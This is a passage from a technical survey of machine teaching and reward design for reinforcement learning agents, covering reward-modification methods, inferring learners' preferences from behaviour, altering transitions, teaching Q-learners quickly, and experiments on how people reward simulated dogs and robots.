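|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 0.27 | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Action hacking | −2.04 | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Grass and mud | −9.54 | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

On the cliff, Constrain-and-Optimize keeps the policy it started with, which reaches the goal by a longer path away from the edge. None of the alternatives it tried saved enough modification cost to make up for a lower score. QGREEDY's policy moves back and forth between the start and the square below it. This earns −1 at every step, so its score is −1, and the other 2.93 of its value is modification cost.

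The search makes the most difference in the action-hacking world. The best-scoring admissible policy heads right for G2, but if the learner slips upwards, it has to pass up a reward of 50 at G1 for one of 10 at G2. The teacher must overcome this difference of 40 even though the learner seldom faces the choice. Constrain-and-Optimize instead sends the learner left to G3, so the learner gives up only a 20% chance of reaching G1. Ignoring travel costs, going right would earn it an average goal reward of 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 18, which is 13 more than it gets at G3.

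In the grass world, the best-scoring admissible policy takes the learner around the grass to the goal it already preferred. Constrain-and-Optimize sends the learner to the other goal, which gives a lower score but is easier to force. QGREEDY does worst, with a value of 17.26.

Each value in the table combines cost and score, so the table doesn't show how much of a difference comes from each. The ratios between values are also meaningless, because adding 1 to every original reward would lower every value by 1 without changing what the teacher has to do. The fall from 14.96 to 3.82 therefore doesn't mean that the teacher's cost fell by three-quarters.

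The searched policy can't score higher than the best-scoring admissible one, so any improvement must come from a lower modification cost. That cost was lower by at least 11.14 in the action-hacking world and at least 1.54 in the grass world. The reduction was larger than these figures to the extent that the searched policy scored worse than the best-scoring one.

The original optimal policy has the lowest value in every world, but it breaks the teacher's rule. The prohibition raises the value of the searched policy above that minimum by 1.32 on the cliff, 5.86 in the action-hacking world and 17.46 in the grass world. Much of the increase in the grass world may be lost score, since the original rewards for grass are high.

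Banihashem and colleagues also varied the margin from 0 to 1 and λ from 0 to 10. A larger margin hurt Constrain-and-Optimize and QGREEDY less than the two targets chosen for their scores, probably because both methods consider the cost of forcing a policy. A larger λ helped the high-scoring targets more. They report that Constrain-and-Optimize consistently beat the other two admissible targets, although it only tied with one of them on the cliff at the default settings. They didn't compare it with the exact optimum, so we can't tell from these results how much further the objective could fall.

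### From tables to larger worlds

Constrain-and-Optimize works only in tabular settings, where the teacher can list every state and action and change each reward separately. The grass world, for example, has 24 accessible squares. A robot with a camera would have too many states to list, and its learning algorithm would generalise between them, so a change meant for one state could affect its behaviour in others. Banihashem and colleagues suggest extending the method to function approximation, which replaces the table with a formula or neural network that estimates values from a state's features.

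*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), a later work on a neighbouring problem, includes an analysis of a teacher that eliminates actions one at a time. In each state, the teacher first gives the worst action the lowest permitted reward and all the others the highest. The learner then divides its choices equally among the others, and the teacher gives the next-worst action the lowest reward too. With four actions, only one remains after three rounds. If the teacher stopped earlier, the learner would be indifferent among the remaining actions, which gives it more freedom than the surrogate does. But every reward ends up at one of the permitted extremes, so the method does nothing to keep the modification small.

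*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) deals with ties between policies under a limited reward budget. In one case it analyses, the designer places bonuses on a chosen set of states and wants the learner to spend as much time in them as possible. If the best design leaves some of the budget unused, the designer can add the same tiny bonus to every chosen state. This raises each policy's value to the learner in proportion to its value to the designer, so the learner chooses the tied policy that the designer values most. The bonus is too small to make a previously inferior policy optimal. It may also be too small to affect a learner that accepts any policy within a fixed ε of the best, the kind Banihashem's margin is designed for.

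## Teaching when the learner's preferences are unknown

So far, the teacher has known the learner's reward function, but parents usually don't know their child's. They can watch him walk to the park and stay there, but they can't see that the park is worth 1 per step to him and home is worth 2. The payment that would bring him home depends on both numbers.

Asking the learner about its preferences may not help much. In *Enabling Environment Design*, Zhang and Parkes doubt that a learner could accurately report how much it values a single state, or compare policies it has never considered. A teacher who can't control the learner's actions also can't make it answer questions. The teacher therefore has to infer the learner's preferences from its behaviour.

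### What behaviour leaves open

If all the child's rewards were ten times as large, his policy would be the same on every square, but the incentive needed to bring him home through the park would rise from 0.908 to 9.08. The parents can't distinguish these two cases by watching him in an unchanged environment, however long they watch.

His behaviour may also not reveal the relative sizes of his rewards. If the park is worth 1 per step, a child who starts at school will stay in the park if home is worth less than about 9.72 to him. The parents would have to offer him a reward of 1.14 if home were worth nothing to him, but only 0.08 if it were worth 9. Seeing what he does from other squares would help, because a child who valued home at 9 would go straight there from most of the grid. It still wouldn't reveal the overall scale of his rewards.

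The teacher can derive the same kind of Q-value inequalities from an observed policy as from a target policy, except that the unknowns are now the learner's own rewards. Many reward functions satisfy these inequalities, including the one that is zero everywhere, since a learner with no preferences might follow any policy.

### Guess, offer and observe

The teacher can learn more about the learner's preferences by offering incentives and seeing how the learner responds. Zhang and Parkes call this active indirect elicitation. In each round, the teacher guesses a reward function that fits all the behaviour seen so far. Under this guess, some incentive within the budget must also lead the learner to a policy that the teacher values more than the best one seen so far. The teacher offers that incentive and observes the learner's new policy.

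If the learner doesn't follow the predicted policy, the guessed reward function was wrong. The learner's new policy must be optimal under its true rewards plus the incentive, and this condition gives new inequalities that may rule out many other reward functions.

If the learner does follow the predicted policy, the teacher's guess at the reward function may still be wrong, but the teacher has found a better policy than its previous best. From then on, it considers only reward functions under which it could induce an even better policy within its budget.

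Suppose some parents want their child to do his homework and practise the piano. Each task is worth 3 to them, and they can spend up to 4 on paying him. He does neither unless they pay him. Homework costs him 1 in effort and piano practice costs him 2.5, but his parents don't know this. For simplicity, he does a task whenever the payment covers its cost.

| Round | Guessed cost of homework and piano | Payments offered | What he does | What the parents learn |
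|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 5 | 2 and 0 | Homework | Homework costs at most 2 |
| 2 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | Homework | Piano costs more than 2 |
| 3 | 1.3 and 2.7 | 1.3 and 2.7 | Both | Homework costs at most 1.3, piano at most 2.7 |

The first guess predicts his behaviour correctly even though it sets the cost of piano practice at twice the true figure. The parents drop it because, if it were true, they couldn't afford anything better than homework alone. After the third round they have everything they want, so they stop without learning the exact costs. They spend 4 when 3.5 would have been enough, but under a fixed budget they have no reason to look for the saving.

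Simply offering the whole budget from the start wouldn't solve the problem, because the parents also have to know how to divide it.

### Why the search ends

Zhang and Parkes prove that the search ends whichever guesses the teacher makes. They require every incentive to make the predicted policy optimal by a margin ε in Q value, assuming the guess is correct. The prediction then also holds for any reward function close enough to the guess.

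If no state's reward differs from the guess by more than δ, the value of any next state differs by at most δ/(1 − γ). The gap between two Q values can therefore change by at most 2γδ/(1 − γ), which is no more than ε when

δ = ε(1 − γ)/(2γ).

A failed prediction thus rules out every reward function in a box around the guess, with sides of length 2δ. Since the rewards are bounded, the teacher can rule out only finitely many such boxes before no reward functions are left.

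The number of successful predictions is also limited. The teacher accepts a guess only if it would, if correct, raise the best value so far by at least κ, and that value can't exceed the value of the teacher's best possible policy. The search stops when no remaining guess meets this condition. The result is then at most κ worse than the best a teacher who knew the true rewards could secure with the same budget and margin.

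This makes κ a tolerance in the sense used earlier. With a κ of 4, the parents in the example would have started with a guess under which the child would do both tasks, since homework alone is worth only 3 to them. They would have stopped as soon as the child did one task, because the other could add only 3 more.

The proof allows far more rounds than anyone could carry out. With a margin of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.7, each box has sides of about 0.004. If rewards range from −4 to 4, about 10⁵² such boxes fit into the space of reward functions for a 16-state world.

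The budget also gives only limited protection during the search, because it caps what the learner would collect by following the predicted policy, and a learner with different rewards may collect more. For example, the payments that brought the child straight home were 0.70 on the square below the school and 7.72 at home, with a total discounted value of 1.398. If the parents offered the same payments to a child who valued the park at 0.9 and home at 1.5, he would stop on the square below the school and collect 0.70 at every step, for a total of 1.63. The parents could withdraw the offer once they noticed, but Zhang and Parkes's count of rounds doesn't include the cost of such mistakes.

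### How many rounds it takes

Zhang and Parkes tested the search on the child's walk home, in grids of up to 16 states. They set both the margin and κ to 0.01. On the four-by-four grid, the parents' reward for home is worth 0.24 to 0.47 when discounted back to the school, so κ is about 2% to 4% of that discounted value.

They compared four methods, which combined two ways of choosing the guess with two ways of choosing the incentive. The guess was either the reward function furthest inside the region of those still possible, or the one that would give the parents the highest value. The parents then offered either any incentive that achieved the best value for that guess, or the one that achieved it by the widest margin.

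The most effective method chose the guess furthest inside the region and the incentive with the widest margin, so that a failed prediction would rule out a large region of reward functions. This method averaged fewer than seven rounds at every problem size. Choosing the guess with the highest promised value and ignoring the margin did badly in the smaller grids, but all four methods averaged fewer than 15 rounds in the larger ones. These counts include the rounds needed to prove that nothing better was possible.

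The averages come from only ten random instances per setting, and the simulated children all planned perfectly and revealed their whole policy after each offer. The best method also must solve up to three of the slow mixed integer programs in each round.

### Searching for one target policy

The search is easier if the teacher has a single target policy. Zhang and Parkes study this case in *Enabling Environment Design*, and Zhang and colleagues develop it further in *Policy Teaching through Reward Function Learning*. The teacher stops when the learner follows the target policy, or when the budget is too small to induce that policy under any remaining reward function. Each round requires solving only a linear program.

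The number of rounds also has a much lower bound. With a fixed target, all the conditions are linear, so the reward functions that remain possible form a convex set. If the teacher guesses the set's centre of mass and the prediction fails, the new inequalities cut away everything on at least one side of some plane through that point. A theorem by the mathematician Branko Grünbaum guarantees that each side of any such plane contains at least 1/e of the volume, or about 37%. The number of rounds is therefore at most

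|S| · log_b(R_max/δ), where b = 1/(1 − 1/e) ≈ 1.58.

Here R_max is the largest absolute reward the learner might have. For 16 states and the values used above, the bound is about 263 rounds, compared with 10⁵² boxes. Doubling the range of possible rewards adds only about 24 rounds.

The exact centre of mass is very hard to compute, but the average of random points from the region is nearly as good. This average preserves the logarithmic bound with high probability, and the teacher can compute it in polynomial time. That time still grows with the sixth power of the number of states, so doubling the number of states multiplies it by 64. Zhang and Parkes suggest a faster linear program that searches for a guess well inside the region and an incentive with a wide margin, much like the best method for the child's walk.

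Zhang and Parkes tried this on a simulated advertising network, in which an advertiser pays a publisher to arrange the links on its website in a certain way. The search took about ten rounds on average in worlds with up to 100 states, though they don't give the number of trials or the spread of the results. In *Policy Teaching through Reward Function Learning*, Zhang and colleagues also found linear programs of this kind effective on a simulated advertising network. Together with the experiment on the child's walk, these results suggest that the worst-case bounds greatly overstate the number of rounds a teacher would need.

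The volume argument doesn't apply directly to a teacher who wants the highest value. For this teacher, a reward function remains a candidate if the budget is enough to induce at least one of many better policies. The set of candidates is therefore a union of convex sets, one for each policy, so its centre of mass may be a reward function that the teacher has already ruled out. An admissible set creates the same difficulty for a teacher who knows the learner's rewards.

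In *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, Zhang and colleagues show that a value-seeking teacher can get a logarithmic bound if the region stays convex. The teacher checks whether any remaining guess would allow a value halfway between the best found so far and the highest conceivable one, then repeats the check on the remaining half. They also consider a teacher with a finite list of possible learners, who needs at most as many rounds as the number of halvings plus the length of the list. With 20 candidates, a value range of 4 and a κ of 0.01, this comes to 9 + 20 = 29 rounds.

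The same approach works if the teacher changes the learner's surroundings instead of the rewards, because the learner's behaviour there still provides inequalities on the same unknown rewards. *Computational Environment Design* (Zhang, 2012) later applied the approach to crowdsourcing, using models of workers' behaviour to design tasks and workflows automatically.

A learner that isn't myopic could ignore small offers in the hope of larger ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that a teacher can still succeed with such a learner if the teacher cares only about one target and the learner prefers any offer to none. The learner may hold out for a while, but the teacher will stop making offers if it concludes that the target is out of reach. A sufficiently patient learner therefore eventually follows the target.

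### When the teacher doesn't know the best behaviour

All these searches assume that the teacher knows how actions lead to new states and what each state is worth to the teacher. In *Teaching Reinforcement Learning Agents via Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Shi and Shen (2023) drop both assumptions. Their motivating example is a mobile phone network in which each phone picks the radio channel that gives it the best connection. The base station is meant to improve the performance of the whole network, but it can't choose the channels and has no advance information about which choice would be best.

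Yang and colleagues let the teacher learn by trial and error too. When the learner acts, the world produces two rewards, X for the learner and Y for the teacher. The teacher sees both, adds an adjustment a to the first, and passes on X + a. The learner doesn't know that anyone has changed its reward. The teacher wants to maximise the total of

Y − α|a|,

where α is the cost of changing the reward by one unit. Unlike payment cost, this charges the teacher for cuts as well as bonuses. Unlike modification cost, it charges only for rewards the learner actually receives, and does so each time.

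An adjustment can't improve the reward Y from the action the learner has just taken, so in that step it only costs money. It pays off later if it changes what the learner does next. The teacher therefore faces a sequential decision problem, which Yang and colleagues call the teaching MDP:

- The state contains everything the teacher has observed, namely the learner's past states, actions and adjusted rewards, its current state and action, the two new rewards, and the state that comes next.
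- The action is the adjustment a.
- The transition adds the adjusted reward to the learner's history. The learner then chooses its next action by its own learning rule, and the world responds.
- The reward is Y − α|a|.

One episode of the teaching MDP lasts for a learner's entire training. The teacher teaches M learners one after another and updates its policy after each. It can use any reinforcement learning algorithm for these updates, and it doesn't need to know the learners' algorithm. However, each learner's learning rule is part of the MDP's transitions, so what the teacher finds out from one learner helps with the next only if the two learn in similar ways.

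The teacher's regret is the total amount by which its results fall short of those of the best teaching policy, summed over all M learners. Yang and colleagues state that some way of updating the teacher's policy keeps the regret, with high probability, within

Õ(poly(length of training, |S|, number of adjustments) · √M),

where |S| is the number of states in the teaching MDP and Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. They leave the proof to a later version of the paper. Because of the square root, the bound on the average shortfall per learner falls to a tenth when the number of learners rises a hundredfold.

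The problem is that |S| is very large, since every possible history is a separate state. With five actions and two possible rewards, each step has ten possible outcomes, so 100 steps can produce 10¹⁰⁰ histories. Even if the bound grew only with the square root of |S|, it would not be useful until the teacher had taught about 10¹⁰⁰ learners. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and in their experiments they replace the full history with a short summary.

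### Teaching bandits and a grid-world learner

They first tested the method on a five-armed bandit, a problem with a single state and five actions, or arms. One arm, the target, was worth 1 to the teacher on average, and the others were worth nothing. The learner used UCB-1, which picks the arm with the highest average reward so far plus a bonus for arms it has tried less often. The teacher could change each reward by −1, 0 or 1. The teacher's summary of the history contained each arm's average reward and number of pulls, which is all the information UCB-1 uses.

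Yang and colleagues compared the learned teacher with three fixed rules that were given the target from the start. The first cuts the reward of every non-target arm to 0, the second also raises the target's reward to 1, and the third only raises the target's reward. The table gives the teacher's total reward minus adjustment costs. The second column gives the target's average reward to the learner before any changes, so teaching is hardest when this average is 0.1.

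| α | Target's reward to learner | Learned teacher | Cut others | Cut others, raise target | Raise target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 5.1 | −21.2 | −11.2 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 21.3 | 30.1 | −8.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 49.7 | 58.2 | −4.1 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 25.1 | 21.2 | 33.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 38.7 | 37.5 | 38.5 | 33.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 57.7 | 68.2 | 42.5 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 65.9 | 23.2 | 70.6 | 37.6 |
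| 0.1 | 0.5 | 70.5 | 70.8 | 78.6 | 53.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 75.9 | 75.4 | 82.1 | 74.6 |

The learned teacher has the highest average, 45.5 compared with 40.6 for the best fixed rule. But it comes first in only two of the nine settings, and in one of those it leads by just 0.2, well within the reported variation. Its advantage is that it stays within 10.5 of the best method in every setting, while the three fixed rules fall behind by as much as 47.4, 62.3 and 58.2.

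The fixed rules do badly when their adjustments cost too much or have too little effect. When α is 1, for example, raising the target's reward by 1 costs the teacher as much as the pull is worth, which is presumably why the last rule earns exactly nothing. A teacher who knew the target, the cost and the learner's preferences could pick the best fixed rule for each setting and would usually beat the learned teacher. Without that knowledge, the learned teacher may be the better choice because it is never far behind the best fixed rule.

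Yang and colleagues also tried a grid world with two goals. The learner loses 1 for each step and gains 1 at its own goal. The teacher gets 1 if the learner reaches that goal, but more if it visits a second goal, whose location the teacher doesn't know at first. One move in ten goes in a random direction. The learner uses Q-learning, and its table of estimated Q values is the summary of its history. A teacher who could only watch the learner would need to know its learning rule to reconstruct the table.

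After training, the teacher had found the second goal and could lead the learner to it. Yang and colleagues show this with maps of how often the learner visited each square. They don't report the adjustment cost or compare the result with any other method, so we can't tell whether the teacher kept that cost low.

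## Steering a learner while it is still learning

A learner that plans once responds only to the rewards it faces at that moment, but one that updates its estimates after every step also responds to the order in which rewards arrive. Suppose such a learner values an action at 0 and, after each try, moves its estimate halfway towards the reward received. If the teacher gives 1 and then −1, the estimate goes to 0.5 and then to −0.25. Reversing the rewards takes it to −0.5 and then to 0.25. If its only alternative is worth 0, the learner would drop the action in the first case and keep it in the second.

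Timing also matters because a learner's current choice affects where it goes next, so each reward influences which lessons the teacher can give afterwards. Yang and colleagues' teacher had to discover these effects by trial and error, but a teacher who knows how the learner updates can work them out in advance.

### Changing the world between updates

In behaviour cultivation, the teacher leaves the learner's rewards alone and changes how the world responds to its actions. Rabinovich and colleagues introduce the idea with the example of a parent teaching a child to ride a bicycle. The child would still fall off after watching the parent ride, and sweets would make him try harder without making him steadier. It is more practical to fit safety wheels and raise them a little at a time.

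The learner improves its policy in rounds, using policy iteration. In each round, it calculates the value of every state under its current policy, then shifts towards actions that lead to more valuable states. Between rounds, the teacher may alter the transition probabilities. The learner has no information about the teacher and plans as though the current probabilities were permanent.

In ordinary policy iteration, the learner switches completely to the best action it can find, so a small change to the transitions may have no effect or a very large one. Rabinovich and colleagues smooth the learner's response by having it take each action with a probability proportional to exp(τ · Q), where Q is the action's estimated value and a higher τ brings the learner closer to always taking the best action. This smoothness lets the teacher find good changes to the transitions by numerical optimisation.

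Let x_t be everything the learner carries over from round t, such as its policy, and let u_t be the teacher's alteration in that round. The learner updates by the rule x_t = F(x_{t−1}, u_t), and the teacher chooses the whole sequence of alterations to minimise the total cost over all rounds. A large alteration in the first round may reduce this total if the learner needs little correction later.

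### One cost for deviation and intervention

To calculate the cost of a round, Rabinovich and colleagues compare two random processes. In the actual process, the learner follows its current policy π in the altered world, with transitions T_u. In the ideal process, it follows the target policy π† in the original world, with transitions T₀. The probability of going from state s and action a to state s′ and action a′ is

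P(s′, a′ | s, a) = T_u(s′ | s, a) · π(a′ | s′) in the actual process, and

P*(s′, a′ | s, a) = T₀(s′ | s, a) · π†(a′ | s′) in the ideal one.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution p is from another, q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(i) · log(p(i)/q(i)).

It is zero when the two are equal, and large when p gives a high probability to something that q makes rare. The Kullback-Leibler rate extends this to processes that run over time. It is the average divergence per step, weighted by the long-run share of time w(s, a) that the actual process spends on each state-action pair:

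Cost = Σ w(s, a) · D(P(· | s, a) ‖ P*(· | s, a)).

Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, this cost splits into two parts:

Cost = Σ w(s, a) · D(T_u(· | s, a) ‖ T₀(· | s, a)) + Σ w(s) · D(π(· | s) ‖ π†(· | s)).

The first part charges the teacher for altering the world, and the second charges for the learner's departures from the target.

For example, suppose a courier can deliver parcels by a short, steep route or a long, flat one. The short route succeeds on 80% of attempts and the long one on 50%, and the courier earns 1 for each delivery. The same two routes are open after every attempt, so only the chances of success matter. With τ at 7.32, the courier takes the short route on 90% of attempts. The teacher wants the courier to take the long route on 90% of attempts, and can make the short one harder. The costs below use natural logarithms.

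| Success rate on short route | Attempts by short route | Charge for deviation | Charge for alteration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (unaltered) | 90% | 1.758 | 0 | 1.758 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.511 | 0.112 | 0.622 |
| 20% | 10% | 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 12% | 6% | 0.011 | 0.063 | 0.074 |

Cutting the short route's success rate to 20% is a bigger alteration than cutting it to 50%, but the charge is smaller because the courier then seldom takes that route. In this respect the charge resembles payment cost more than modification cost. The charge is lowest when the success rate is cut to about 12%, which makes the courier avoid the short route slightly more than the target policy requires.

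The rate becomes infinite if anything happens in the actual process that never happens in the ideal one. This learner occasionally tries every action, so the target policy must also give every action some probability. The teacher also cannot make a transition possible if it was impossible in the original world. For example, the rate can stay finite if the teacher makes an existing bridge slippery, but not if it adds a bridge where there was none.

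### A detour and a circle

Rabinovich and colleagues tested the method on a four-by-four grid in which each square has a random height. A move between squares of equal height nearly always works. A move uphill often fails and may send the learner sideways, while a move downhill may carry it too far. The learner gets a reward of 1 for any action that ends on the goal square and −1 for any other action.

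The learner found the shortest path in four rounds of policy iteration on its own, and in three when the teacher altered the terrain to guide it. Saving one round on a single terrain is weak evidence of how much time a teacher could save elsewhere.

The next target policy avoided the middle of the grid and followed the edge to the goal. The learner adopted this detour in four rounds, the same number it had needed to find the shortest path by itself. The altered transitions corresponded roughly to a terrain with a hole in the middle, which the learner avoided because it would have been hard to climb out of. The total cost was 7.17, compared with 2.15 for helping the learner find the shortest path.

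The average change to each transition probability fell from 0.058 in the first round to 0.036 in the last, so the teacher was still altering the world when the test ended. A teacher that only speeds up the discovery of the shortest path can eventually stop, because that path remains the learner's best policy without help. The detour was not the best policy in the original world. If the teacher restored the terrain and the learner kept updating, the learner would have an incentive to return to the shorter path. It would therefore still need the teacher's changes to keep taking the detour.

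The last test used a two-by-two grid in which the learner had to keep moving in a circle. Rabinovich and colleagues achieved this by altering the transitions, and argue that a teacher who can only change the rewards for states could not. If moves always succeed and the learner may stay where it is, the reason is that staying on the square with the highest reward is worth at least as much as going round.

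This argument doesn't apply to a teacher who can reward actions. Ma and colleagues' two-state learner moved at every step once the teacher raised the reward for moving and lowered the reward for staying. So although Zhang and Parkes's state-based payments can't produce the circle, rewards for actions can.

### Teaching a Q-learner in as few steps as possible

A teacher in a hurry may care more about time than about the size of the changes. Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2020), in *The Teaching Dimension of Q-learning*, put no price on rewards and ask how many steps a teacher needs. Their main example is Q-learning, in which the learner keeps a table with an estimated Q value for each action in each state. After taking action a in state s, receiving the reward r and arriving in s′, it updates one entry:

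new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · the highest Q value in s′).

The learning rate α determines how quickly new experience replaces old. The learner usually takes the action with the highest Q value, but with probability e it explores by trying another. The teacher can see the Q table, knows the rule, and stops as soon as the target action has the highest value in every state.

Since rewards can be any size, a single reward can move the action just taken to the top or bottom of its state's Q-value ranking. Suppose the target action has a Q value of 0 and its best rival has 5. If α is 0.5, γ is 0.9 and the highest Q value in the next state is 2, a reward of 10.2 raises the target's Q value to 0.5 × (10.2 + 1.8) = 6. But the teacher can give this reward only after the learner has tried the target action.

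If the learner ranks the target last among A actions and never explores, it will try each of the others first, and the teacher must punish them one by one, which takes A − 1 visits to the state. An exploring learner may try the target early by chance, and the teacher can then reward it and finish. It may also waste a visit by repeating an action the teacher has already punished. When the target starts in last place, these two effects cancel, so the expected number of visits is A − 1 whatever the value of e.

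How long those visits take depends on what the teacher controls. Goldman and Kearns defined the teaching dimension by the hardest rule in a class. Zhang, Bharti and colleagues likewise calculate the expected number of steps for the hardest combination of world, target policy and initial Q table, for each of four kinds of teacher.

The table also shows their reasoning applied to one lesson in a simple world. The learner starts at one end of a corridor, ten moves from a room with five possible actions. It ranks the target action in that room last. Each episode lasts 20 steps, after which the learner returns to the start. In the corridor, it already prefers to walk forwards, but it explores 10% of the time. A forward move drops it into a pit half the time, and any other action always does. Once in the pit, it stays there until the episode ends.

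| What the teacher controls | Worst case for S states and A actions | Steps for the lesson in the room |
|---|---|---|
| State, action, reward and next state | S | 1 |
| State, reward and next state | S(A − 1) | 4 |
| Reward, and which of the possible next states comes next | Grows with SAH · (1/(1 − e))^D | About 230 |
| Reward only | Grows with SAH · (1/((1 − e)p))^D | About 235,000 |

Here H is the length of an episode, p is the smallest nonzero transition probability, and D is the number of moves needed to reach the most remote state.

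A teacher who can place the learner in the room needs only four visits, or one if the teacher can also choose the action. Otherwise, the teacher has to wait each time for the learner to walk the length of the corridor. If the teacher can prevent the falls on forward moves, the learner still has to avoid exploring ten times in a row, which has probability 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, so each visit takes 2.9 episodes on average. If the teacher controls only the rewards, the probability falls to 0.45¹⁰, and each visit takes about 2,900 episodes.

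Exploration usually helps a learner working alone find better actions, but here it slows teaching. Without exploration, the lesson would take 80 steps if the teacher could prevent the falls and about 82,000 if the teacher could only change rewards. The delay that remains in the second case comes from randomness in the environment, so no choice of rewards can remove it.

The exponential growth with D results from requiring the right action in every state, however hard it is to reach. Zhang, Bharti and colleagues note that even without a teacher, some Q-learners can find a policy whose value is within δ of the best, in a number of steps that grows with H³SA/δ². The distance D doesn't appear in this bound because states that the learner hardly ever reaches contribute little to a policy's value. A teacher who cares only about value could therefore skip the room at the end of the corridor.

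If every state is reasonably easy to reach, teaching by reward takes a number of steps that grows only with HSA. This is a factor of H² fewer than the bound for learning alone, even though the teacher teaches the exact policy. Teaching by demonstration can be even faster because the teacher can show the right action without waiting for the learner to try it.

### Leading the learner to the lesson

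The teacher may have to teach a learner to reach a remote state before it can correct the learner's behaviour there. NavTeach, an algorithm by Zhang, Bharti and colleagues, leads the learner there with temporary lessons that can contradict the target policy.

In a simple example, a dog starts on the rightmost of four tiles in a row, with its home just beyond that tile. The teacher wants it to go right from all four tiles. If the dog always goes right, it reaches home and starts again on the same tile, so it never visits the other three. The teacher must therefore first teach it to go left.

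NavTeach finds the shortest route from the start to every state and combines these routes into a tree. It then works through the tree from the ends of the branches back towards the start. In the dog example, the teacher first teaches "go left" on the three tiles nearest home, then "go right" on the leftmost tile. It then changes "go left" to "go right" on the second tile from the left, then the third, and finally the tile beside home. Because the teacher finishes the farthest tiles first, the dog never has to cross a finished tile to reach an unfinished one.

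If the learner wanders off the route, the teacher chooses rewards that leave its Q values unchanged, so that the detour doesn't undo earlier lessons. NavTeach has to teach each link of the tree only once, however many states lie beyond it. With a teacher who can choose among the possible next states, it needs at most

(2S − 1)(A − 1) · H · (1/(1 − e))^D

steps on average. This matches the worst-case lower bound apart from a constant factor, but it needn't be the shortest way to teach a particular learner in a particular world. Finding that is NP-hard, because it can amount to finding the shortest tour of a network of one-way streets.

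The results also apply to SARSA, a related method in which the learner makes each update one step late and may need twice as many visits to a state. Zhang, Bharti and colleagues leave open whether the results hold for learners that adjust their policies directly, without a table of Q values, or when rewards must stay within a fixed range. If rewards cannot exceed 1, the teacher may need several visits to achieve what a single reward of 10.2 would do.

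### What people do as teachers

People who reward a learner may expect it to try to collect as much reward as possible, or to treat each reward as a comment on the action it has just taken. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) designed a virtual animal-training task to find out which of these expectations people's feedback fits.

Feedback that makes sense as a comment can mislead a learner that maximises reward. Suppose parents give a child 1 for each step towards home and −0.5 for each step away. He can step back and forth indefinitely, gaining 0.5 each round trip, and never arrive. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2019 experiment by Ho and others in which people made this kind of mistake. They had to teach simple learners to follow a trail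 through a three-by-three grid, but the learners often found loops that earned net reward instead.

The row of four tiles comes from an experiment by Chuang and colleagues. They first trained a computer teacher on the task with deep reinforcement learning. It learned to lure the dog left and then reverse the lesson, which took 11 steps on average. They also proved that the best possible teacher needs the same number of steps for every kind of dog they used, provided the dogs start with the same preferences. They therefore attributed differences in people's success to what people assume about a learner.

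Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reported the larger version of the study in a paper of the same title. They recruited 791 people online and kept 749 for analysis. Each person had to train three dogs of one kind, with up to 40 steps per dog. After every step, they used a slider to give feedback between −1 and 1. They could see the dog's current Q values and its plan for each tile. Half the groups could also see how the Q values would change as they moved the slider.

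Four kinds of dog were Q-learners with a learning rate of 0.9 and different discount factors. Two others ignored the future and either added up or averaged all the feedback they had received for each action on each tile. All of them explored 10% of the time.

| Kind of dog | Success with preview | Success without preview | Steps when successful, with and without preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner, γ = 0 | 51.3% | 47.4% | 20.9 and 22.3 |
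| Q-learner, γ = 0.1 | 47.1% | 46.5% | 21.3 and 22.5 |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.45 | 36.9% | 35.2% | 21.5 and 23.8 |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.9 | 21.9% | 24.6% | 22.0 and 25.2 |
| Adds up feedback | 30.1% | 33.3% | 20.6 and 24.3 |
| Averages feedback | 26.7% | 26.3% | 21.8 and 21.2 |

People did best with dogs that took only immediate feedback into account, but even then they failed about half the time. When they succeeded, they took roughly twice as many steps as the computer teacher. The preview slightly reduced the number of steps but had no significant effect on the success rate. In the smaller version, with 305 people and 915 training sessions, teaching also became easier as the discount factor fell.

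Chuang and colleagues conclude that people expect a learner to be short-sighted. The limits of the slider may be part of the explanation, because their proof that all the dogs are equally teachable allows rewards of any size, while the slider goes no lower than −1. Suppose a dog with a discount factor of 0.9 has learned to value the next tile at 2. Even with the harshest possible feedback for stepping there, it still values the step at −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8. A teacher can avoid this problem by giving tiny rewards from the start, but one who begins with generous praise may struggle to undo its effect.

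The two dogs that only add up or average feedback don't look ahead either, yet people found them much harder to teach than the short-sighted Q-learners. Old feedback also affects them for longer. After three rewards of 1 for going left, a dog that averages its feedback needs more than three full punishments before it values that action below zero. A Q-learner that has a learning rate of 0.9 and ignores future rewards needs only one. Forgetting quickly is an advantage in this task because the teacher has to reverse an earlier lesson.

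The success rates in the table are probably too low. Chuang and colleagues excluded 203 of the 2,247 dogs because these dogs had learned the target policy in fewer steps than the computer teacher needs. They attributed this to luck or a misunderstanding of the task. But the computer teacher's 11 steps are an average, so even a perfect teacher would sometimes finish sooner. Counting these dogs would raise the overall success rate from about 35% to about 41%.

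Chuang and colleagues also tested how much the timing of the feedback mattered. For each person, they simulated 1,000 Q-learners that received the same feedback for each action on each tile, but in a random order. None of them learned the target policy.

### Training people to reward robots

When people misjudge how a machine learns, designers can build machines that learn the way people expect, or they can train the people. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) tried the second approach in *Training People to Reward Robots*. Participants had to teach a small robot arm to reach a point by rating eight examples, each showing the arm's position and a proposed movement. The robot then estimated Q values from the ratings and used them to plan. Its formula for Q has eight unknown weights, so at least eight ratings are needed to determine them. Unlike the dogs, the robot changes its behaviour only after it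 has received all the ratings, so the difficulty is in giving the right rewards rather than timing them.

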